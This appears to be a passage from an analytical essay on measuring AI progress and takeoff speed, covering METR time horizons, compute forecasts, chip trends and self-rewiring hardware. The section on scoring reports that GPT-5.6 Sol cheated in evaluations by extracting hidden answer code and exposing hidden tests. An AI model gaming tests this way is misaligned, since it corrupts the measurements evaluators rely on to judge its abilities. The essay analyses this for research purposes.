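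One reply is to measure something people already care about instead of capability. To a company that pays programmers $60 an hour, the work in a task at the limit of the horizon became worth about $210 more with the first step and $505 more with the second, before allowing for failures. Whether intelligence rose in proportion makes no difference to the company. Similarly, the date when AI will complete month-long research projects half the time is the same whether the axis shows minutes, doublings or points.

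This is convincing for thresholds and less so for acceleration, because hours of work depend on who does the work and which tasks are in the sample. When METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The difference between test tasks and ordinary ones may be a bigger problem. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used figures from inside AI companies and found that models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of that gap comes from the choice of people, since an expert in a task's area may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained,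 and Naam thinks the gap is growing.

METR has tried to bring its tasks closer to such work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from an extended collection of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these tasks are much longer and more open-ended, and some capabilities still improve exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A growth rate measured in hours therefore applies only to a particular mixture of tasks. Measuring in money has a similar weakness, because the price of a kind of work falls once AI can do it cheaply, and the earlier wage then overstates what the work is worth.

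These doubts apply directly to the most prominent claim of acceleration in 2026. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure has a definite meaning only if the index has equal intervals, and it also depends on which models are in the chart. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and no other change of pace. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted quite well. A single jump and a steeper slope lead to different forecasts, because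 only the steeper slope keeps adding to progress.

### The narrow human range

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that people would misread AI progress even if it were steady. He drew on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued that people think of intelligence as running from the village idiot to Einstein, but that the two would be almost in the same place on a scale with room for mice and possible machines. If a mouse scored 10, the least able adult 60 and Einstein 62, and AI gained one point a year, it would take fifty years to get from the mouse to the adult and two more to reach Einstein. Observers who compared AI only with people would report fifty years of failure and then a sudden leap.

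Yudkowsky also thinks the leap in effects would be real. In a written debate about what chimpanzees imply for AI, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's design but nowhere near 10 percent of humanity's impact on the world. Since fairly few genetic changes separate chimpanzees from humans, he concluded that a small improvement in design can bring a huge gain in what a mind can do. He added that many effects have thresholds. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but produced no useful amount of power.

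The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had made the opposite case in his essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He expected very powerful AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI, and to change the world a great deal by itself. His test for a slow takeoff was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He answered the point about chimpanzees by observing that evolution never selected them for usefulness. A quantity that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly as a side effect of something else. Companies will work directly on making AI useful, so he expected its usefulness to improve much more smoothly.

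Yudkowsky granted that the curve should look somewhat different when people aim for generality. But he called the rest of the argument an argument from ignorance, because a difference between evolution and engineering does not show that engineering will be smooth. He also doubted that partly capable AI could transform the economy in time. A vaccine designed in an hour instead of a day reaches patients hardly any sooner if regulators cause most of the delay.

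Christiano's reply has held up better so far for work at a computer, where AI well below a professional's level has had paying users for years. This does not test Yudkowsky's claim about a later threshold. Smooth progress can also be fast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Christiano himself now sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government.

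The remedy for measurement is to include tasks far below the human range. METR's horizon covers tasks that take people from seconds to many hours, so it recorded progress even when models were too weak for any employer to give them a job. A test that starts near human level behaves as Bostrom predicted. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve by working out the rules as they go. The best model scored about 0.5 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard set-up. The Epoch index rose at its usual rate over the same months, so the leap on ARC-AGI-3 is poor evidence that AI in general had sped up. Adding easier tasks helps only at the lower end of the scale, because researchers cannot time people on tasks that people cannot do.

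### Choices about scoring

People who agree on the tasks and the unit must still decide what counts as a success. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it put code in its draft submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the 50 percent horizon under three rules for what counts as a success.

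| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above that, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. How cheating is counted also changes the direction of the trend. Claude Mythos Preview had scored at least 16 hours in March. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than that under METR's usual rule, but if cheating counts as success, the horizon could have doubled about every three weeks.

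METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. This is a sensible way to decide whether a model is dangerous but a poor way to look for acceleration, because an analyst who uses the old trend to interpret a surprising result is less likely to notice that the trend has changed. Scoring cheating by the same rule for every model doesn't entirely solve the problem either. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. If newer models cheat more, counting cheating as failure lowers their scores more than it lowers older models' scores.

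GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 raised a similar dispute about the harness, the software that passes information between a model and its test. The score of 62.7 percent came from a neutral harness that the ARC Prize Foundation uses for every developer. The model scored 99.9 percent the same day with another harness, which had features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the higher figure as proof that the model "saturates" the test. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation cautioned that even a perfect score would not establish general intelligence, because the puzzles are closed and predictable in ways the real world is not.

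The preceding six months of progress raised the score from 0.5 to 62.7 percent, and the change of harness raised it from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. The first gain is larger in percentage points (62 against 37), but the second is larger on an S-shaped curve like Epoch's. If $p$ is the score as a fraction, the position on such a curve with a slope of 1 is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which makes the gains 5.8 and 6.4 units. This measure is very sensitive near the ceiling, and a final score of 99.0 percent would have reduced the second gain to 4.1. Comparing every model on the neutral harness avoids mixing the two effects. But customers will use GPT-6 Astra with whatever software makes it work best, and if such software improves faster than the neutral harness, scores on the neutral harness will understate how quickly AI is becoming useful to them.

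## The case for tracking computing capacity

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR treated cheating. Hardware leaves less room for such disputes, because people can count chips. Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, and estimates chip sales from financial reports. For the H100 and H200, two closely related Nvidia chips, it estimates sales of about 649,000 in the second quarter of 2024, with a 90 percent range from 552,000 to 762,000. That range is proportionally far narrower than METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimates for China are less reliable, and Epoch AI warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei's chips too literally.

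Operations per second also have a true zero and equal intervals, which capability scores lack. Ten thousand chips can do twice as much arithmetic as five thousand of the same type, and this comparison doesn't require assuming an S-shaped curve.

The main reason to track hardware is that all AI runs on it. A company can't train a model with more computation than its chips supply, and it can't run a million copies of an AI engineer on chips with room for a thousand. Better software reduces the computation each copy needs, but the stock of chips still limits what anyone can do in a given month.

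Hardware is also easier to forecast. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) separate how much computation will be available from what it will achieve, and find the first question much more tractable. They estimate that computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, which means it has doubled roughly every 20 months and risen more than 30-billionfold in total. METR's time horizons, by comparison, go back only to 2019.

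### From the brain to a date

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the price trend to forecast human-level machines in *Mind Children* (1988), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did much the same in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Their argument depends on three premises: that the brain's work amounts to some number of operations per second, that the price of computation will keep falling, and that human-level AI will follow once enough computation is cheap.

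To estimate the brain's computation, Moravec started with the retina, because programmers had already made computers do similar work. In a 1998 version of the argument, he took the retina to detect edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, and the whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so

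$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 \times 10^5 = 10^{14} \text{ instructions per second}$$

In 1988, Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take $10^{13}$ calculations a second. Ray Kurzweil's estimate was $2 \times 10^{16}$, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. Joe Carlsmith compared several such methods in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He thought $10^{15}$ was probably enough, given the right software, but he took values from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ seriously.

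The price trend then converts the estimate into a date. If the brain does $B$ operations a second, a fixed budget buys $C$ today, and that amount grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln(B/C)}{\ln g}$$

If $g$ is 1.5, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing capacity moves the date by less than six years. Carlsmith's whole range spans a factor of ten thousand, which moves the date by about 23 years. Much of the argument's appeal is that even a very crude estimate of the brain's capacity gives the date to within a generation.

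The trend is less uniform than the formula suggests. Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that the speed of an ordinary processor running a single thread of instructions grew by 52 percent a year in the 1980s, but that growth had slowed to only 3 percent a year by 2018. This lengthened the doubling time from 20 months to 23 years. Further gains came from specialised chips such as Google's first TPU, which ran neural networks 29 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Extending the price trend therefore assumes that there will be another source of gains when today's chips stop improving.

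The hardware forecasts are now old enough to check. The last column of the table uses the peak speeds of Nvidia graphics cards that sold for $699.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Expected in a $1,000 computer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | $10^{13}$ | by 2030 | a 2017 card reached it |
| Moravec, 1998 | $10^{14}$ | in the 2020s | a 2020 card reached it |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | about 2020 | the 2020 card fell short by a factor of more than 100 |

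The comparison somewhat favors Moravec, because graphics cards reach these speeds only on simple, repetitive arithmetic, and the 2020 figure is for low-precision numbers. He had also expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach $10^{13}$ before 2010. IBM's Roadrunner reached $10^{15}$ in 2008 for about $100 million, so $10 million bought about ten times the speed he had forecast.

Kurzweil's error is more relevant to takeoff. He thought the doubling time for computation per dollar had shrunk from three years in the early twentieth century to one year by its end, and he wrongly expected it to keep shrinking. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, a collection of estimates from Epoch and others, reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 21 months.

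The forecasts about AI itself are harder to score. Roadrunner had a hundred times the computing power that Moravec estimated in 1988 a brain would need, and nobody knew how to make it think. But one section of *Mind Children* predicted human equivalence in 40 years, which implies 2028, and Kurzweil expected a computer to pass for a person in typed conversation by 2029. Those dates look far more reasonable in 2026 than they did in 2008, even though the best models still fail Epoch's employee standard. This supports tracking hardware, although two forecasts that share a method don't provide much evidence that the method works.

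### From running a brain to training a model

Training a modern AI system takes far more computation than running it, so a computer as fast as the brain is of little use to a developer who can't afford the training. In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, instead asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and used biology to estimate a range.

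Her lowest anchor was the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At $10^{15}$ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to $10^{24}$ operations. Her highest was all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about $10^{41}$ operations. She gave most weight to values in between, which assume a neural network that needs about as much computation to run as a brain and learns the way today's networks do. The computation needed to train such a network depends partly on how long it must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. If that takes a year rather than a second, each lesson takes vastly more computation.

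A training run becomes affordable in the first year $t$ when

$$S(t) \times H(t) \times A(t) \geq R$$

Here $S$ is the most anyone will spend on one run, $H$ is the number of operations a dollar buys, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency relative to 2020, and $R$ is the computation required with 2020 methods. Cotra spread her uncertainty about $R$ across the anchors and got a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she revised it to about 2040.

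Training runs had passed the lowest anchor by 2022. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, was not transformative, though Epoch AI estimates that training it took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, 500 times as many as a human upbringing on Cotra's figures. Cotra had given this anchor little weight, partly because a baby's brain starts with a design that evolution produced.

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. A brain and an AI program may use computation in completely different ways, so measuring how much a brain uses doesn't establish how much an AI needs. He compared the exercise to forecasting AI from the brain's power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but a thinking machine's power needs depend on its design. A better method could need far less computation than a brain uses, but if an essential idea is missing, no affordable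 amount will be enough. We therefore can't predict when the software will exist from when hardware will match the brain. Yudkowsky accepted that more computation makes AI easier to build, but not that anyone could use this to predict the year AI will arrive.

One reply is that software tends to follow hardware. Researchers can't find out which methods work on a large scale until they can afford to try them, and for decades few researchers worked on neural networks, until graphics chips made it cheap to train big ones. If new methods arrive fairly soon after the hardware that suits them, a hardware trend is useful even without a correct theory of the brain. This supports a rough forecast of steady progress, but it does little to defend the anchors. Even if training computation kept growing fivefold a year, it would take 24 years to get from $10^{24}$ to $10^{41}$, so an analyst with Cotra's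 model and perfect data on chips still couldn't tell whether the threshold was two years away or twenty.

### Current hardware trends

Hardware has no single growth rate, because chips' arithmetic performance, their memory and the number of chips in use grow at different rates. The table combines estimates collected by Heffernan with Epoch AI's own, including a figure for new capacity from its *Data Insights*. The rates for memory and communication come from *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami et al., 2024), which compares two decades of server hardware.

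| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed of an AI chip | 1.36 times | long-run record to 2024 | Heffernan |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | since 2023 | Heffernan |
| Energy efficiency of leading clusters | 1.34 times | 2019 to 2025 | Heffernan |
| Memory speed | 1.26 times | about 20 years to 2024 | Gholami and colleagues |
| Speed of links between chips | 1.18 times | about 20 years to 2024 | Gholami and colleagues |
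| Computation used to train leading language models | 5 times | since 2020 | Heffernan |
| Performance of leading clusters | 2.5 times | 2019 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Power and hardware cost of leading clusters | 2 times | 2019 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Total installed AI computing capacity | 3.3 times | since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity of chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times | since 2024 | Epoch AI |

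The measured growth rate also depends on which chips are counted. A study of Nvidia's data-centre chips alone, which Heffernan also cites, found that their 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, compared with 2.3 years for AI chips in general.

In January 2026 the world's stock of AI chips passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Those chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes. The largest single site in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a power capacity of about 946 megawatts. Data of this kind also show that China is behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

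Training computation has grown much faster than chips have improved. Heffernan cites Epoch's breakdown of the annual growth for leading models since 2018, which is 1.7 times from more chips, 1.5 times from longer training runs and 1.4 times from faster chips. These multiply to about 3.6, less than the fivefold growth in the table, because the table's figure covers only language models and a later period. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips contributed about a quarter of the growth. Longer runs can't contribute much more. If training runs started at three months and lengthened by half every year, they would take 15 months after four years, and competitors with newer chips could start later and still finish first.

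### Why operations per second can mislead

*Transformative AI and Compute* points out that a chip's quoted speed is a peak. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An H100 can do almost 600 eight-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. But when a language model writes one token (a word or part of one) for one user, the chip needs to do only about two operations for each byte of the model it reads, so its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

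Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the model produces a token for all of them. But every user also needs memory for a cache of the session so far, and with AI agents this cache becomes very large. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and the hardware behind them, describes agent sessions that grow past 100,000 tokens and reuse the same cache at every step. If a group of chips has 200 gigabytes free after loading the model and each session needs 10, it can hold 20 sessions. Doubling the chips' arithmetic speed without adding memory would not increase that number.

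Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which rates hardware for inference (running a trained model). The index estimates how many agent requests each chip can serve at once, given the limits of its arithmetic, memory and links to other chips. In the standard workload, each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones.

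The index greatly changes the ranking of chips. Nvidia's GB300 has about 2.5 times the eight-bit speed of an H100 but about 25 times its inference capacity, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Some of this difference comes from the links between chips. The GB300 works in groups of 72 and has about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of the B300, which uses the same silicon in groups of eight. More of it comes from memory. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and Epoch rates the GB300 at only 8 times the H200's capacity, so the better memory alone must be worth a factor of about three.

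Total capacity has also grown faster when measured by inference for agents than by eight-bit arithmetic. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by a year earlier. Eight-bit capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 and inference capacity for agents by a factor of 4.6. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in inference capacity. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, supplied about 73 percent of the inference capacity but only 50 percent of the peak arithmetic.

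These figures are estimates of what chips could do. iXBT reports that when Epoch tested the Kimi K3 model on a GB300, it got about half the throughput that the index predicted. Storage and software can matter as much as the chip. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the companies WEKA and Nebius in which an eight-chip machine produced 3.7 times as many tokens after it gained shared storage for old session data. Without that storage, 60 percent of the machine's work reading in text repeated work it had already done.

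The index also depends on the workload Epoch chose. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that agents vary widely in how much memory they need for each unit of arithmetic, so a different standard task would give different ratings and perhaps a different growth rate. Hardware measures therefore lose some of their objectivity as they become more relevant to what AI does. Counting operations avoids the need to choose a workload, but it would have missed a factor of 1.8 in a single year.

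Even a complete measurement of one machine gives a range rather than a single number. Nexithon Technologies quotes results for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system, which produced about 49,000 tokens a second when it served 1,536 requests at once, or 32 per request. With five requests, it produced only 804 tokens a second, or 161 per request. A laboratory could use such a machine to run many slow AI researchers or a few fast ones, which could have quite different effects on the speed of a takeoff.

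### What the hardware trends say about takeoff

None of these series shows the shrinking doubling times that would suggest a takeoff in progress. The sharpest rise came in 2023. By Epoch AI's estimates, the chips Nvidia sold in the last quarter of that year had nearly six times the computing capacity of those it sold a year earlier. Sales have grown more slowly since then, and so has the installed stock. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and its 2.6-fold growth to mid-2026 was slower still.

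Much of the 4.6-fold growth in inference capacity came from a single change of chip generation. Moving from the H200 to the GB300 multiplied capacity per chip by 8, while the next step, to Vera Rubin, should multiply it by about 2.2. Epoch expects growth to slow, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity can't keep growing 4.6-fold if the additions to it grow only 3.3-fold.

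Much of the growth comes from spending. If the capacity of new chips rises 2.5 times a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much, buyers must be spending about 70 percent more each year. Genewein and colleagues put the growth in investment over the past decade higher, at about 2.5 times a year. The capital spending of the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion that year, up 77 percent. If that growth continued, they would spend about $7 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of current annual American GDP. Investors would need to see very large revenue from AI long before then.

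A company's computing capacity can grow faster than the world's for a while if the company takes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computation rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It also found that much of the world's AI hardware is outside the leading laboratories, which leaves them room to expand. But a company that started with a tenth of the world's stock and grew fourfold a year while the stock tripled would own all of it after about eight years. Because a laboratory's computation can accelerate even when the world's supply does not, the laboratory's figure is probably the better one to watch for signs of a takeoff at that laboratory.

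Power may become a limit sooner than money. Energy efficiency improves by 34 percent a year, so a cluster whose performance grows 2.5-fold a year needs almost twice as much power each year. If the largest site's power doubles every year, starting from Colossus 2, the largest site in 2030 will need about 15 gigawatts, more than all the world's AI chips needed at the start of 2026. Power stations, grid connections and chip factories take years to build, and hiring more programmers can't speed that up much.

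These delays limit what hardware growth can contribute to a rapid takeoff. In six months, a stock of chips that grows 2.6-fold a year grows only about 1.6-fold. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in that time, most of the gain would have to come from better software or from putting existing chips to new use. Steady hardware growth makes a rapid takeoff driven mainly by new chips unlikely, but it is poor evidence against rapid takeoff in general, because one could be over before chip sales changed noticeably.

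Moving existing chips to a new use would take many of them away from paying customers. In mid-2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continued, it expected a shortage that would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones.

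## The case for tracking hardware that learns and rewires itself

Counting chips treats their circuits as fixed, but some chips can be rewired. If an AI could rewire the circuits it runs on, it could fit the hardware to its code as well as improve the code. With ordinary chips, fitting the hardware to the code means designing and manufacturing a new chip, which takes years. Software can load a new circuit into a reconfigurable chip in less than a second. People who worry about a rapid takeoff should therefore track how far machines can change their own circuits.

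A commenter in Grace's 2014 reading group suggested that an AI could optimise configurable hardware, and thought this would enlarge the hardware overhang (the hardware beyond what the software needs) and make a rapid takeoff more likely. For example, if rewiring let each copy of the AI run on a quarter of the circuits, the same machines could immediately run four times as many copies.

Hardly anyone has developed this idea into a forecasting method. Moravec and Kurzweil counted operations per second, and Cotra's formula has no term for a machine's ability to change itself. Engineers publish many figures on hardware that learns, but usually to show that it saves energy or can simulate a brain. Anyone who wants to forecast takeoff from progress in such hardware has to build the case from those figures.

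### How hardware can change after it leaves the factory

A field-programmable gate array is a grid of small cells joined by wires and switches. Bits in the chip's memory determine what each cell computes and where its inputs come from, so writing new bits produces a new circuit. But Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose estimated in 2007 that a circuit built this way took up about 35 times the area of the same circuit in a fixed chip and was more than three times slower. Ready-made blocks for common operations such as multiplication narrow the gap, but a self-rewiring AI would have to make up for the remaining gap before it had an advantage over an AI on fixed chips.

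Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain. Their artificial neurons send each other brief signals, called spikes, over connections called synapses. Each synapse has a stored strength, or weight. Intel's *Beyond Today’s AI* describes the company's first Loihi chip, from 2017, which had about 130,000 neurons and a programmable learning engine in each of its 128 cores. These engines follow local rules, which change a synapse using only information available at that synapse. Ordinary training instead calculates the error in the network's final output and sends corrections back through every layer.

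A common local rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If one neuron fires shortly before another, the synapse from the first to the second gets stronger, because the first may have helped to make the second fire. If it fires shortly afterward, the synapse gets weaker:

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -A_-\, e^{\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$$

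$\Delta w$ is the change in weight, and $\Delta t$ is the time from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's. $A_+$ and $A_-$ set the largest possible changes, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the effect fades. If $A_+$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is 20 milliseconds, a 10-millisecond gap raises the weight by 0.061, and a 60-millisecond gap raises it by 0.005.

A chip can adjust synapses based on spike timing without calculating exponentials. Each neuron has a number called a trace, which jumps when the neuron fires and then fades. When one of the two neurons joined by a synapse fires, the synapse changes by the value of the other neuron's trace. This rule picks up regularities in timing, but its changes don't depend on whether the outcome was a success or a failure. Three-factor rules add that dependence by multiplying the change by another signal, such as a reward. *Online Continual Learning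 on Intel Loihi 2 via a Co-designed Spiking Neural* (2025) describes one such rule for Intel's second Loihi chip, where each synapse stores a weight, a delay and a tag, and the learning engine updates the weights on all cores in parallel every 20 time steps.

Memristors take this further by storing the weights in the same components that do the arithmetic. A memristor's resistance depends on the voltages it has received in the past, and it keeps that resistance afterward. In a grid of memristors, the current that flows out of column $j$ is

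$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

where $V_i$ is the voltage on row $i$ and $G_{ij}$ is the conductance (how easily current flows) where the row and column meet. This is the weighted sum that neural networks calculate constantly, and the grid produces it without fetching any weights from a separate memory. Voltage pulses can then change the conductances, so the grid can also learn. According to *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), researchers have used memristor arrays for basic spike-timing learning and for classifying patterns, which is still very far from training a language model.

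Links between chips can change as well. In 2023 Norman Jouppi and colleagues described a Google supercomputer with 4,096 AI chips, whose optical switches change these links by redirecting light with tiny mirrors. Operators can give each job a different network layout or route around a broken part. Of these kinds of rewiring, this is the closest to the hardware behind leading AI models, but it changes only how data travels between chips.

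In neuromorphic systems, the links between chips can also affect what the hardware learns. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *DarwinWafer* that slow connections between separately packaged chips disturb learning that depends on spike timing. In an exaggerated example, if a spike left 10 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fired but took 15 milliseconds to arrive, $\Delta t$ at the synapse would be −5 milliseconds instead of 10, and the synapse would weaken instead of strengthening. Zhu and colleagues shortened the connections by mounting 64 chips on a single silicon wafer.

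### Thompson's evolved circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex reported an experiment in which a computer found a circuit by trying out designs on a real reconfigurable chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) gives the details. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this easy, but Thompson didn't provide one. The chip's cells reacted within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones repeated, so the circuit had to produce slow behaviour from fast parts.

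Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip, and 1,800 bits specified the circuit there, which allowed about $10^{542}$ settings. The computer began with 50 random strings of bits. It loaded each into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and calculated a score:

$$F = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

Here $i_t$ is the output voltage added up over burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. The score is high when the average outputs for the two tones differ greatly. Thompson chose the almost equal constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero.

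The computer then produced the next generation. It kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones from parents chosen with a preference for high scores, usually by joining part of one parent to part of another. It also flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. The search worked only because the score rewarded very small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts, which recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed.

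No circuit in the first generation could do the task at all. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800, the best circuit's only fault was rapid glitches during one of the tones, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Each test took about five seconds, so reaching that point took roughly 12 days of testing.

Thompson froze the circuit's 100 cells one at a time to see which ones mattered, and only 32 did. A few of those had no wired path to the output, but freezing them still made the circuit worse. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, and later tests suggested that they changed the delays of signals passing next to them. Those tests also showed that the circuit was inactive while the input was high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a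 pulse, its output correctly reflected the pulse's length. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this behaviour, and Thompson never fully explained it.

The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon it had evolved on. When Thompson loaded the best design into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. It also did worse on another chip of the same model. A 60-watt light bulb near the chip or an open window on a cool evening changed the temperature enough to cause errors. However, another design in the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new corner, and 100 more generations of evolution, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance.

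The experiment supports one part of the claim about takeoff. A simple search produced a circuit that used physical effects engineers normally try to suppress, and the circuit needed remarkably few components. But an ordinary computer did the rewiring, not the circuit itself, and it used a scoring rule that Thompson had written. Rewiring can lead to runaway improvement only if it makes the machine better at rewiring, and learning to distinguish two tones did not make the circuit any better at designing circuits.

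### Neurons, synapses and energy

Figures are easier to find for neuromorphic systems than for self-rewiring ones. The table covers four large systems, using announcements by Intel and Zhejiang University, the synapse count in eHangzhou's *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025), and measurements by Zhu and colleagues. The synapse count for Pohoiki Springs is calculated from Intel's figure of 130 million synapses per first-generation Loihi chip.

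| System | Date | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Power per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pohoiki Springs (Intel) | March 2020 | 100 million | about 100 billion | under 500 watts | under 5 microwatts |
| Hala Point (Intel) | April 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2,600 watts | up to 2.3 microwatts |
| Darwin Monkey (Zhejiang) | August 2025 | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 2,000 watts | about 1 microwatt |
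| DarwinWafer (Zhejiang) | September 2025 | 0.15 billion | 6.4 billion | about 100 watts | 0.7 microwatts |

The number of neurons in the largest system grew about twentyfold between March 2020 and August 2025, or a doubling every 15 months, but the number of synapses hardly changed. Pohoiki Springs had about 1,000 synapses per neuron, while Darwin Monkey has about 50. The human brain has about 10,000, by the estimates Zhu and colleagues use. Neural networks store most of what they learn in their connections, so the synapse count is probably the better guide to how much these machines could learn.

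Some of those synapses may also be unusable. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026) examines a machine whose chips can each take signals from at most 224 sources. If a network needs 280 sources for one chip, the chip loses the connections from 56 of them (a fifth), even if it still has free synapses.

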